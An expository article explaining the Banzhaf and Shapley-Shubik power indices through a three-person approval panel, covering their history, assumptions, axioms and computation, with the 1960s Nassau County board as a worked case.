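# Power indices for measuring how much each approver's vote decides

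## Approval rules and pivotal members

A power index measures how much influence a decision rule gives each member of a group over the group's decisions. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have computed power indices for the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. The two best-known, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index, both start from the observation that a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often that member's vote changes the outcome. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, illustrates this with a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so the member with 48 percent needs one ally, just as the member with 15 percent does.

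Power computed this way is *a priori*, meaning that it comes from the rule alone, without data on what the members want, whom they trust or how well they argue. Napel concedes that such figures may help little in predicting a particular vote. They are more useful for comparing the roles a rule assigns, finding out who gains when the rule changes, and designing new rules. The arithmetic is the same outside politics, wherever an action needs several people's approval, such as a company payment or a step an AI system proposes.

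### A panel of three approvers

Suppose an organisation sends certain actions for approval to a panel made up of a lead, L, and two deputies, D1 and D2. An action goes ahead if L and at least one deputy sign. The form has three signature lines, so each person seems to hold a third of the decision.

The *approval rule*, which specifies every set of people who can together approve an action, leads to a different answer. Each of the three people says yes or no, so there are eight possible combinations.

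| L | D1 | D2 | Result | Who could reverse the result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approved | L |
| yes | yes | no | approved | L, D1 |
| yes | no | yes | approved | L, D2 |
| yes | no | no | refused | D1, D2 |
| no | yes | yes | refused | L |
| no | yes | no | refused | L |
| no | no | yes | refused | L |
| no | no | no | refused | nobody |

A member is *pivotal* when changing their vote would change the outcome, given how the others vote. L is pivotal whenever at least one deputy signs, which is the case in six of the eight combinations. Each deputy is pivotal in only two. D1's signature, for example, matters only when L has signed and D2 has not. If L refuses, approval fails whatever D1 does, and if both L and D2 have signed, D1's signature is unnecessary.

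Under a *k-of-n rule*, any k of n equal approvers suffice. Under a plain 2-of-3 rule, each person is pivotal in four of the eight combinations. The panel's rule differs from this only in the row of the table where both deputies say yes and L says no. Changing that result from approval to refusal raises L's count from four to six and lowers each deputy's from four to two. Whoever added the condition about L may have thought of it as a modest safeguard. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik warned of this kind of surprise in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), writing that a revised voting system can easily conceal a bias that its designers neither suspected nor intended.

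The count weights all eight combinations equally, but a real panel may not produce them equally often. If all three people approve nearly everything, the top row, where only L is pivotal, will occur most days.

### Coalitions, swings and special positions

Voting theorists usually work with sets of members, which they call coalitions, instead of a full table. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover dislike the word "coalition" because it suggests a standing alliance. A *winning coalition* is a set whose joint approval suffices. The panel has three of them: L with D1, L with D2, and all three members together. A winning coalition is *minimal* if it would lose without any one of its members. L with D1 and L with D2 are both minimal, but the full panel is not, since it would still win if either deputy left.

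The minimal winning coalitions determine the whole rule, because extra support never hurts a proposal. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, make this one of three conditions that any sensible decision rule must meet: a proposal passes if everyone says yes, it fails if everyone says no, and if it already has enough support, it still passes when one more member switches from no to yes.

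A *swing* for a member is a winning coalition that would lose if that member left it. L has three swings and each deputy has one. Each swing corresponds to two rows of the table, one where the member says yes and one where the member says no and everyone else's answer is the same, so L's three swings make six rows. Usage varies a little between authors. Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* uses "swing" for the Banzhaf index and "pivotal" for the Shapley-Shubik index, where the pivotal member is the one who changes the result as supporters join in some order.

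L is also a *veto holder*, a member without whom no coalition wins. Neither deputy has a veto alone, but the two can block an action together because L needs a signature from at least one of them.

If the rule changes so that L's signature is enough even when both deputies refuse, L becomes a *dictator*, whose yes or no settles the matter however the others vote. D1 and D2 become *dummies*, members who are never pivotal. They may still read the files and sign the forms, and D1 may even seem fairly effective, since the outcome matches D1's vote in four of the eight combinations. Felsenthal and Machover attribute this kind of success to luck. A dummy is on the winning side in half of all combinations, by happening to agree with the people who decide.

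### Weights and quotas

Many bodies write their approval rules as vote counts. Each member has a *weight*, the number of votes they cast, and the *quota* is the number of votes needed for approval. The usual notation lists the quota first and then the weights, so [3; 2, 1, 1] describes a body with a quota of 3 in which one member casts two votes and two others cast one each.

The panel's rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which L has two votes, each deputy has one, and approval requires three. L and one deputy have three votes together, and all three people have four. L alone has only two, as do the two deputies together, so the same three coalitions win as before. L has twice a deputy's weight but is pivotal three times as often.

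The weights are partly arbitrary. *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives [51; 50, 49, 1] as another rule in which the heaviest member has a veto. Its winning coalitions are exactly the same as the panel's. The member with 50 votes can win with either of the other two, who together have 50 votes and fall one short. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote therefore have identical roles.

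A member has a veto in a weighted rule if everyone else's votes together fall short of the quota. Without L, the panel has only 2 of the 3 votes it needs, so L has a veto. D1 has no veto because the other members still have 3 votes. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel writes the UN Security Council's rule as a weighted rule with a quota of 39, seven votes for each of the five permanent members and one for each of the other ten. If a permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes.

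A small clause, such as a tie-break, can change such a rule completely. The HKUST notes add one to [3; 2, 1, 1], where the vote ties 2–2 only when L opposes both deputies. If L may break the tie, the rule becomes [3; 3, 1, 1] and L is a dictator. If D1 may break it, the rule becomes [3; 2, 2, 1], an ordinary 2-of-3 rule in which any two members can approve and L has no veto.

A member with voting weight can also be a dummy, one whose vote never decides the outcome. The HKUST notes describe a Canadian parliament in which the Liberals held 109 seats, the Tories 107, the New Democrats 31 and smaller groups 17. Any two of the three larger parties could reach the 133 seats needed for a majority, so the New Democrats had as many ways to be decisive with 31 seats as the Liberals had with 109. The smaller groups were dummies because their 17 seats could never turn a minority into a majority, even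 if they all voted together.

Some approval rules cannot be expressed as weights and a quota. Suppose an action needs one signature from each of two departments, with A and B in one and C and D in the other. A and C can approve together, and so can B and D. If the rule had weights, each of these pairs would reach the quota, so the four people together would hold at least twice the quota. But A and B cannot approve together, and neither can C and D. Each of these pairs would fall short of the quota, so the same four people would hold less than twice the quota. This is a contradiction, so no set of weights can represent the rule. Napel uses this argument for a rule with six voters.

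The HKUST notes turn the argument into a general test. When winning coalitions trade members under a weighted rule, their combined votes stay the same, so at least one of them must still win. If a trade makes them all lose, the rule is not weighted. Conversely, any rule that passes this test for all possible trades is weighted.

Canada's procedure for amending its constitution fails the test. An amendment needs at least seven of the ten provinces, and those provinces must hold at least half of the population. If two winning groups of seven provinces trade Ontario for Prince Edward Island and Newfoundland, one group is left with only six provinces, and the other has eight provinces with too few people. Such rules can still be written as several weighted rules that an approval must satisfy at once. Canada has one count for provinces and another for population, and the two departments have a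 count each. A power index needs only the list of winning coalitions, so it applies whether or not weights exist.

### Two meanings of quorum

In computer security, a quorum usually means the number of people who must approve, as in a 2-of-3 rule. In parliaments, it more often means the number who must be present for a vote to be valid. *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) calls the first an *approval quorum* and the second a *participation quorum*. Britain's House of Commons has a participation quorum of 40 of its 650 members. Referendums in Germany and Hungary have an approval quorum, so a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes and the support of a quarter of all voters. Turkey's parliament uses both kinds of quorum for ordinary motions. A third of the members must attend, and the motion needs yes votes from a majority of those present and from at least a quarter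 of all members.

The difference matters because a presence requirement lets members block an action by staying away. Suppose the panel now decides in meetings that are valid only if all three people attend. L and D1 favour an action and D2 opposes it. If D2 attends and votes no, the action passes because L and one deputy have approved it. If D2 stays away, the meeting is invalid and the action fails, so the presence requirement gives D2 a veto that the original rule did not.

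The table of eight combinations has no row for an absent member. An analyst who records D2's absence as a no will look up the row "yes, yes, no" and wrongly conclude that the action passes. Laruelle and Valenciano therefore allow four choices instead of two: yes, no, abstaining and staying at home. With a participation quorum, an opponent cannot always tell in advance whether voting no or staying away will do more harm to the proposal. Suppose a committee of five needs three members present and more yes than no votes. If the only members present are two supporters, an opponent should stay away, because attending would complete the quorum and lose the vote by two to one. If another opponent is also present, the quorum is already complete, and the opponent should attend to force a tie.

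Opponents do use abstention on a large scale to defeat proposals. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) describes Italy's 2005 referendum on stem-cell research and fertility treatment. The Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain. About 88 percent of those who voted wanted to remove limits on research, but the proposal failed because only about a quarter of the electorate took part. In the paper's mathematical model of a large electorate, some supporters of the status quo gain by abstaining under a participation quorum, while everyone does best to vote sincerely under an approval quorum.

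It is less certain how far that result applies to real elections. Maniquet and Morelli themselves cite a rival model, based on parties' efforts to mobilise voters, in which the two quorums did not differ substantially. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) assumes that voting is costly and finds some stable outcomes in which supporters of the status quo abstain and others in which some of them vote. The result is less doubtful for a small panel, because D2 can probably guess how two colleagues will vote.

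The panel's original rule counts only signatures, so it has no such loophole. An unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal, and a yes-or-no model can treat them alike without losing accuracy.

### Origins of the measures

The idea of measuring voting power has been rediscovered several times. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces it to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would dominate the House of Representatives if each state voted as a bloc. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, published the first scientific treatment in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind, but hardly anyone noticed it. He measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. In 1954 Shapley and Shubik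 derived a different index from game theory, which counts the orders of joining a coalition in which a given member turns it from losing to winning. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at much the same idea as Penrose in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in American legislatures, and applied it to bodies such as the county board of Nassau County, New York. His *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) defines a person's voting power as the fraction of all voting combinations in which that person can change the outcome by changing their vote. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), which the sociologist James Coleman published in 1971, separates a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Coleman also objected that Shapley and Shubik had treated a decision as a prize for the winners to divide, when the usual question is whether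 the group will act at all. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the long neglect of Penrose's work let researchers confuse power over the outcome with power to win a share of a prize for decades.

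## The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices

L has three swings on the panel and each deputy has one. Measuring power from these counts requires deciding how much weight to give each swing. The Banzhaf measure weights all swings equally. The Shapley-Shubik index, which came from a different idea of power, gives more weight to swings in very small and very large coalitions.

### The Banzhaf measure

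In a group of n members, everyone except a given member can divide into yes and no in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. The *Banzhaf measure* is the fraction of these divisions in which the remaining member's vote decides the result:

Banzhaf measure = member's swings ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

For each person on the panel, the other two can vote in four ways. L has three swings and so a measure of 3/4, while each deputy has one swing and a measure of 1/4.

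If everyone else flips a fair coin, the four divisions are equally likely and the measure is the probability of being pivotal. It also determines how often a member gets their way. L's vote decides the outcome three quarters of the time. In the remaining quarter, L's coin flip matches the outcome half of the time, so L is on the winning side with probability 7/8. For each deputy, the probability is 5/8. In general, a member's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half of their Banzhaf measure, a relation that Felsenthal and Machover credit to Penrose.

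The panel's three measures add up to 5/4, the average number of people per row of the panel's table who could each have reversed the result. Some rows have two such people, others have one, and the last has none. The *Banzhaf index* divides each measure by this total so that they add up to 1, which gives L 3/5 and each deputy 1/5. Banzhaf did not propose this rescaled version himself. Felsenthal and Machover attribute it to his followers and do not know who used it first.

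### The Shapley-Shubik index

The *Shapley-Shubik index* is the share of all n! orders of joining in which a given member is pivotal, turning a losing coalition into a winning one. Three people can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Pivotal member |
|---|---|
| L, D1, D2 | D1 |
| L, D2, D1 | D2 |
| D1, L, D2 | L |
| D2, L, D1 | L |
| D1, D2, L | L |
| D2, D1, L | L |

L is pivotal in four of the six orders and each deputy in one, so the Shapley-Shubik index is 2/3 for L and 1/6 for each deputy.

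A second version of the formula avoids listing the orders. Suppose a member joins a losing group of s people and makes it win. Those s people could have arrived in s! different orders, and the n − s − 1 people still to come can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. The swing therefore accounts for this share of all orders:

weight of a swing = s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

A member's index is the sum of these weights over all their swings. On the panel, joining one person has a weight of 1/6 and joining two has a weight of 1/3. L can swing the result by joining D1, D2 or both, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. D1 can swing it only by joining L alone, which gives 1/6.

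Both formulas therefore add up the same swings and differ only in the weights. The Banzhaf measure gives each of the panel's swings a weight of 1/4, because it treats every coalition of the other members as equally likely. The Shapley-Shubik index treats every *size* of coalition as equally likely. In a random order, a member is as likely to come first as second or third, so the number of people already in favour is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. Under Banzhaf, the probability that exactly one of the other two members is in favour is 1/2. A deputy is pivotal only when exactly one other member is in favour and that member is L, so switching from Banzhaf to Shapley-Shubik weights reduces the deputies' scores by a larger proportion than L's.

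The Banzhaf index assumes that members vote by coin flip, so in a committee of 15, the 14 members other than the one being measured split seven to seven about 21 percent of the time and all vote yes only once in 16,384 votes. The Shapley-Shubik index gives both events a probability of 1/15. The two indices still often produce similar results. In an example from Napel with votes of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, the largest member has a Banzhaf index of 0.44 and a Shapley-Shubik index of 0.45. Napel notes that the two indices always rank the members of a weighted rule in the same order, although their rankings can differ for rules without weights.

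The story about joining seems odd for an approval panel because it assumes that everyone eventually signs. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, describe a version without this assumption, in which members vote yes or no in a random order and the pivotal member is the one whose vote settles the result. Suppose each member votes by a fair coin flip. If L votes first, only a no settles the result, so L is pivotal with probability 1/2. If L votes second, either vote settles it when the first deputy said yes, but only a no does when the first deputy said no, so the probability is 3/4. If L votes last, the result is still open unless both deputies said no, so the probability is again 3/4. The average of 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4 is 2/3, which is L's Shapley-Shubik index.

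This calculation uses the same coin-flip votes that gave L a Banzhaf measure of 3/4. The two figures differ because the Banzhaf measure is based on how often a person could reverse the result by changing their vote, while the Shapley-Shubik index is based on how often a person's vote settles it. If L, D1 and D2 all sign in that order, D1 settles the result, but only L could reverse it. Exactly one person settles each roll call, so the Shapley-Shubik figures always add up to 1.

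Kurz and Napel prove that the roll-call reading holds for every rule if and only if the votes are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a particular split depends only on how many people say yes, not on who they are. The votes may depend on one another, but L must not be systematically stricter than the deputies.

### What the indices assume about approval

The mathematician Philip Straffin offered another way to compare the two indices in *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*. He gave each member an *approval propensity*, the probability p that the member says yes to a proposal, and assumed that p is unknown in advance and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A member's probability of being pivotal equals the Banzhaf measure if each member's propensity is drawn independently, and the Shapley-Shubik index if all members share a single propensity.

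The panel is small enough to check this by hand. L is pivotal unless both deputies refuse. If the deputies have separate propensities p₁ and p₂, the probability that L is pivotal is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Each factor averages 1/2, so this probability averages 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. With a common propensity p, it is 1 − (1 − p)². The average of (1 − p)² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so L's average falls to 2/3. D1 is pivotal if L signs and D2 refuses. The probability of this averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 with separate propensities. With a common propensity, it is p(1 − p), which averages 1/6.

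A common propensity would suit a panel that receives some proposals nearly everyone likes and others nearly everyone dislikes. L and D2 then tend to agree, so D1 gets fewer chances to decide between them. With separate propensities, knowing that L approved doesn't help predict D2's vote.

Leech shows in *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* that the Shapley-Shubik index requires stronger conditions than the Banzhaf index, because all members' probabilities must come from one common uniform distribution. The Banzhaf calculation multiplies independent propensities, so only their averages matter, and any distributions with a mean of one half give the same result. If the panel's common propensity were always close to 1/2 instead of anywhere between 0 and 1, L's figure would return to about 3/4.

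Felsenthal and Machover accept Straffin's mathematics but object that a common propensity makes the members behave like clones. In their view, this adds information about the people, so the figure is no longer strictly a priori. Independence is also an assumption about people, though easier to defend as a starting point when nothing is known about them. Neither assumption covers approvers who say yes to nearly everything or whose strictness differs in known ways.

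### Influence or a share of a prize

The deeper disagreement is about what the indices measure. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, distinguish two ideas that earlier writers had mixed together. *I-power* is influence, a member's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. *P-power* is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover regard the Banzhaf measure as the right measure of I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index as an attempt to measure P-power.

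Under the influence reading, members vote on a proposal's merits, regardless of the decision rule or how they expect others to vote. The outcome affects everyone, including those who voted against it. No deals are necessary, so this reading also works for a secret ballot. Under the prize reading, members vote to be among the winners. They bargain beforehand, make binding agreements and give the losers none of the proceeds. A secret ballot rules out such agreements, because nobody could tell who had kept them.

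Suppose D1 reads each proposed action, signs if it looks safe and refuses if it does not. D1 gains nothing from being on the winning side, and an unsafe action harms the organisation however D1 voted. D1's power here is clearly a matter of influence, so the relevant figure is the Banzhaf measure of 1/4, the probability that D1's judgement changes the outcome if each of the others is equally likely to say yes or no.

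Suppose each approved action releases a bonus of 600 dollars for the people who supported it, and D1 signs only for a large enough share. Under this prize reading, the Shapley-Shubik index suggests an expected 400 dollars for L and 100 for each deputy. But L needs only one deputy and can make them compete. If D1 asks for 100 dollars, D2 can offer to sign for 50, and D1 can then offer to sign for less. The *nucleolus*, a solution from bargaining theory that minimizes the largest dissatisfaction of any coalition, gives L all 600 dollars. Napel considers it a compelling indicator of power when members vote on how to divide a surplus.

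The *Deegan-Packel index*, which John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed in 1978, gives a third answer. It assumes that only minimal winning coalitions form, that each is equally likely, and that its members divide the prize equally. The panel has two such coalitions, L with D1 and L with D2. L receives half of the prize in both and each deputy receives half in one, so the expected amounts are 300 dollars for L and 150 dollars for each deputy.

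A measure of authority in AI agent systems borrows from the Deegan-Packel index, but this index can assign more power to members with fewer votes. In Napel's example with votes of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, the member with 20 votes gets 0.15 and each member with 15 votes gets about 0.18, because the smaller members belong to more of the minimal winning coalitions. Felsenthal and Machover find such results grotesque and see no convincing reason why all minimal coalitions should be equally likely. Napel is less critical, since some situations may call for a focus on minimal coalitions.

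Three theories of how the prize is divided give L 400, 600 and 300 dollars, so an auditor who suspects deal-making cannot simply switch from Banzhaf to Shapley-Shubik and trust the result. Felsenthal and Machover concede that no index of P-power is fully satisfactory, because nobody has conclusively solved the problem of bargaining among many people. Bargaining experiments only partly help to choose between the theories.

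Approvers who trade favours are also rarely dividing a fixed prize. If D1 signs L's proposal today so that L will sign D1's next week, there is no such prize and the two votes are no longer independent, so neither index describes the arrangement well. The approval form can affect whether such a deal is enforceable, because named signatures let L check that D1 delivered and a secret ballot would not.

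### What rescaling hides

Changing the voting rule can increase or decrease everyone's influence at once, whereas shares of a fixed prize always add up to 1. Comparing the panel with two simpler rules shows what an analyst misses by reporting only shares.

| Rule | Banzhaf measure (L, D1, D2) | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and at least one deputy | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
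| Any two of the three | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All three | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The last two rules give each person the same share in both columns, but each person's vote decides the outcome half of the time under the 2-of-3 rule and only a quarter of the time when all three must sign.

If the organisation replaces the panel's rule with one that requires all three signatures, D1's chance of deciding stays at 1/4. Under the old rule, D1 is pivotal when L signs and D2 refuses, and under the new rule, D1 is pivotal when both sign. D1's Banzhaf index still rises from 1/5 to 1/3, but only because L's chance of deciding falls from 3/4 to 1/4.

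The index can even move in the opposite direction from the measure. Felsenthal and Machover consider a rule under which three people must all approve and a fourth has no vote. If the fourth person gets a vote and approval from any three of the four is enough, each original member's measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8, while their index falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

Felsenthal and Machover had made this mistake themselves. In 1995 they noticed that a member who takes over another member's votes can end up with a lower Banzhaf index, and concluded that the index was unacceptable and only Shapley-Shubik would do. One of their examples has a quota of 11 and votes of 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the largest member takes over one of the single votes, its index falls slightly, from 11/23 to 17/36. Three years later they reversed their position. They had realised that the largest member's chance of deciding rose,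 from 33/64 to 34/64, and that its index fell because some other members' chances rose proportionally more.

The rescaled index is useful for comparing members under one rule, since dividing by a common total leaves their ratios unchanged. L has three times D1's power on either scale. But rescaling removes the probability interpretation, as Napel points out. L's index of 3/5 is L's share of all the panel's swings, not the chance of any event in the coin-flip model. The unrescaled measure is better for judging whether a rule change gave an approver more say.

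### The axioms and the dispute over them

Another way to justify an index is to list properties, called axioms, that any sensible measure of power should have, and prove that only one formula satisfies them all. Napel describes such proofs for both indices, by Pradeep Dubey in 1975 for Shapley-Shubik and by Dubey and Shapley in 1979 for Banzhaf. The two proofs share three axioms. The first is that a dummy has zero power. The second is that power depends on a member's role in the rule, so swapping the names of D1 and D2 changes nothing. The third, *transfer*, is that when a rule gains new winning coalitions, the change in each member's power depends only on which coalitions are new.

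To see what transfer requires, suppose the organisation allows the two deputies to approve an action without L. Adding this coalition to the panel's rule produces the 2-of-3 rule. L's Banzhaf measure falls by 1/4, from 3/4 to 1/2, and each deputy's rises by 1/4. Adding the same coalition to the rule that requires all three signatures lets the deputies approve anything together, which makes L a dummy. L's measure again falls by 1/4, to zero, and each deputy's rises by 1/4. The Shapley-Shubik index also changes by the same amounts under both rules, with L losing 1/3 and each deputy gaining 1/6.

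The fourth axiom fixes the total power and separates the two indices. For Shapley-Shubik, everyone's power adds up to 1. For the Banzhaf measure, it adds up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, a condition that Napel admits is artificial, since it comes close to assuming the result. Later work found more natural axioms, but a single axiom still separated the two indices. Laruelle and Valenciano's *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001), for example, restates the transfer axiom more clearly and reaches the same result.

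Felsenthal and Machover show that Shapley and Shubik were wrong to claim in 1954 that any way of assigning power in a committee other than theirs would lead to logical inconsistency. Shapley's proof of uniqueness covers all cooperative games, in which a coalition can be worth any amount, and it relies on adding games together. Voting rules allow only the values 0 for losing and 1 for winning. If a coalition wins under two rules, adding them gives it a value of 2, so the sum is not a voting rule. Dubey repaired the proof in 1975 with his transfer axiom, but Felsenthal and Machover do not find that axiom compelling for a measure of voting power.

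The main dispute is over the requirement that power must add up to 1. This is natural if power means a share of a prize but hard to justify if it means influence, so critics see the requirement as building the prize interpretation into the Shapley-Shubik index. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, tries to answer them by deriving the index without it. He keeps the transfer and dummy axioms and adds an axiom that, roughly, a member's power should equal the average of their power in the smaller rules that result from removing each member in turn. The added axiom applies only to rules without a veto holder, because the remaining members cannot approve anything once a veto holder is removed. It needs to hold for only one suitable rule for each group of members.

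Under a 2-of-3 rule, if one member drops out, the remaining two must both approve, and each has a power of 1/2 on either index. A member's power is therefore 1/2 when either of the others drops out and zero when they drop out themselves, for an average of 1/3 over the three cases. This average equals the member's Shapley-Shubik index under the original rule, but not their Banzhaf measure, which is 1/2.

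Haimanko proves that the total of 1 can be derived instead of assumed. Whether this makes the index a good measure of influence depends on how natural the averaging seems. In the example, the figure falls to 1/3 only because the average includes the member's own absence. Averaging over only the other two people's absences would give 1/2, the Banzhaf measure.

*Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005) centres on a competing axiom for votes in two stages, called *composition*, which the Banzhaf measure satisfies. It requires a person's power over the final result to equal their power within their own group multiplied by the power of the group's delegate. Suppose three people decide L's vote by majority. Each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 within the group, and L has 3/4 on the panel, so each has 3/8 over the final result. Multiplying the Shapley-Shubik figures, 1/3 and 2/3, gives 2/9, but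 a direct calculation for the five people involved gives 7/30. The Banzhaf measure is therefore much easier to work with in organisations that pass approvals through several layers.

None of these axioms determines which idea of power applies to a given panel. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf measure does not need axioms because its meaning as a probability is enough to justify it, while the Shapley-Shubik index depends on them. Their argument is persuasive for approvers who judge proposals on their merits, but weaker where people vote in a fixed sequence and the question is whose vote decided the outcome, because Kurz and Napel's roll-call result gives the Shapley-Shubik index a clear meaning as a probability too.

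### Computing the indices

For a small panel, a program can go through every coalition. Napel suggests counting from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 and writing each number in binary, with one digit for each member. On the panel, 110 stands for L and D1 in favour and D2 against. The work doubles with each additional member. A computer can easily check the roughly one million coalitions of twenty approvers, but fifty approvers have about 10¹⁵. Twenty people can join in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so programs use the coalition version of the Shapley-Shubik formula instead of listing every order.

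Under a weighted rule, whether a coalition wins depends only on its total votes, so swings can be counted without checking each coalition individually. *Dynamic programming* counts how many coalitions have each vote total, adding members one at a time. If L has two votes, the two deputies have one each and the quota is three, the deputies alone can form one coalition with 0 votes, two with 1 vote and one with 2 votes. L's votes are decisive when the others have 1 or 2 votes, so L has 2 + 1 = 3 swings. The Shapley-Shubik index also requires separate counts for each coalition size.

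The time needed to compute the indices depends on the number of members n and the quota q. The best earlier methods took on the order of nq steps to find all members' Banzhaf measures and n²q steps to find their Shapley-Shubik indices. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) reduces these to about n + q log q and nq log q steps, respectively. For a thousand shareholders and a quota of a million votes, the Banzhaf calculation drops from around a billion steps to around 20 million, ignoring constant factors.

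Kakimura and Terai's method represents a member with w votes by the factor 1 + xʷ. When the program multiplies all members' factors together, the coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that many votes. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and fast methods for multiplying polynomials then recover the coefficients. To count one member's swings, the program divides out that member's factor, which takes about q/w steps. It does this only once for each distinct weight, because members with equal weights have the same number of swings. Kakimura and Terai divide swings by 2ⁿ, so their Banzhaf figure for L would be 3/8 instead of 3/4.

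These methods need whole-number weights and a manageable quota. If the weights are very large, the quota q is too, and the methods lose their advantage. Computer scientists have proved that both indices are hard to calculate exactly in general, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist. These methods can still handle a rule that combines two or three weighted conditions, such as Canada's count of provinces and population, if the program tracks several totals at once.

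In the remaining cases, the program can estimate the indices by sampling. It draws random votes or random orders, checks whether a member is pivotal in each, and reports the fraction. It needs no weights, only a way to tell whether a given set of people can approve. Irwin Mann and Shapley used sampling for the US Electoral College in 1960, two years before they computed its figures exactly. Ten thousand random votes would put L's Banzhaf measure within about 0.01 of 3/4 most of the time. Sampling is much less reliable for members who are rarely pivotal. Someone who decides one vote in a million will almost certainly score zero in a sample of ten thousand, the same as a dummy.

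## Votes without power on Nassau County's board

A few sums can distinguish a dummy from a weak member on a board of six. In the 1960s, a Board of Supervisors governed Nassau County, New York. The Town of Hempstead, with more than half of the county's people, had two supervisors, and the other four municipalities had one each. Since 1917, larger municipalities had cast more votes than smaller ones, and the standard figures for 1964 give the rule [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2].

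| Supervisor | Votes | Share of votes | Swings | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (first) | 31 | 27.0% | 16 | 1/2 |
| Hempstead (second) | 31 | 27.0% | 16 | 1/2 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 24.3% | 16 | 1/2 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 18.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the three largest members reach the quota of 58, since the smallest such pair has 31 + 28 = 59 votes. One of them with all three smaller members falls short, with at most 31 + 25 = 56. The board therefore works like a 2-of-3 vote among the two Hempstead supervisors and Oyster Bay, and the other three members are dummies, although they hold 25 of the 115 votes. North Hempstead has no power even though it has three quarters as many votes as Oyster Bay. If North Hempstead had two more votes and the quota stayed at 58, all three smaller members would have some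 power, because one Hempstead supervisor could win with the support of all three.

The zeros do not depend on the coin-flip model. A different voting pattern might change Oyster Bay's chance of deciding a vote, but North Hempstead's would stay at zero.

The weights for 1958, [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1], have the same effect. Any two of the first three members have at least 16 votes, while any one of them with the last three has at most 14. Published lists disagree about which municipality held which weight, but this does not affect the arithmetic. For 1964, giving Oyster Bay 28 votes and North Hempstead 21 fits the 1970 and 1980 censuses, in which Oyster Bay was clearly the larger town.

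Court records raise a more serious doubt about the 1964 figures, which give Hempstead's supervisors 62 of the 115 votes, or 54 percent. Judge Pittoni, who reviewed the county's next plan in 1972, described the old rule as one vote for every 10,000 residents, with no municipality allowed more than half of the total. Neaher (1984), in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*, quotes a 1970 ruling that Hempstead's supervisors could cast 49.6 percent of the votes. The two accounts conflict unless the county changed the weights between 1964 and 1970. With 49.6 percent, the two Hempstead supervisors would have needed another member's support for a majority, and even Long Beach's two votes could have been enough. The 1964 figures show how a weighted rule can leave half of a board's members without power, but they are weaker evidence of how Nassau's board actually worked.

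### Banzhaf's argument against weighted voting

In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Reynolds v. Sims* that the districts of a state legislature must have roughly equal populations, a principle known as "one person, one vote". It seemed that county boards made up of town supervisors could easily comply by keeping the towns and giving each supervisor votes in proportion to population. Banzhaf's 1965 article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* argued against this approach.

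In his later article on the Electoral College, Banzhaf restated his argument that a voting system exists to give each member some chance, however small, of affecting decisions. A member's voting power is therefore their chance of changing the outcome. Each combination of votes counts equally, because nobody can predict which will occur most often or on the most important issues. Measured this way, power need not be proportional to weight, as North Hempstead's 21 votes show. If equal representation means an equal chance to affect decisions, a court must compare the members' power rather than their votes.

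A bloc's power need not be proportional to its votes, but the gap is not always large. Felsenthal and Machover checked a case that worried Luther Martin in 1787, in which thirteen state blocs in the House of Representatives would have held between 1 and 10 votes each. With a quota of 33 out of 65 votes, each bloc's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its votes, so Martin's concern was unfounded.

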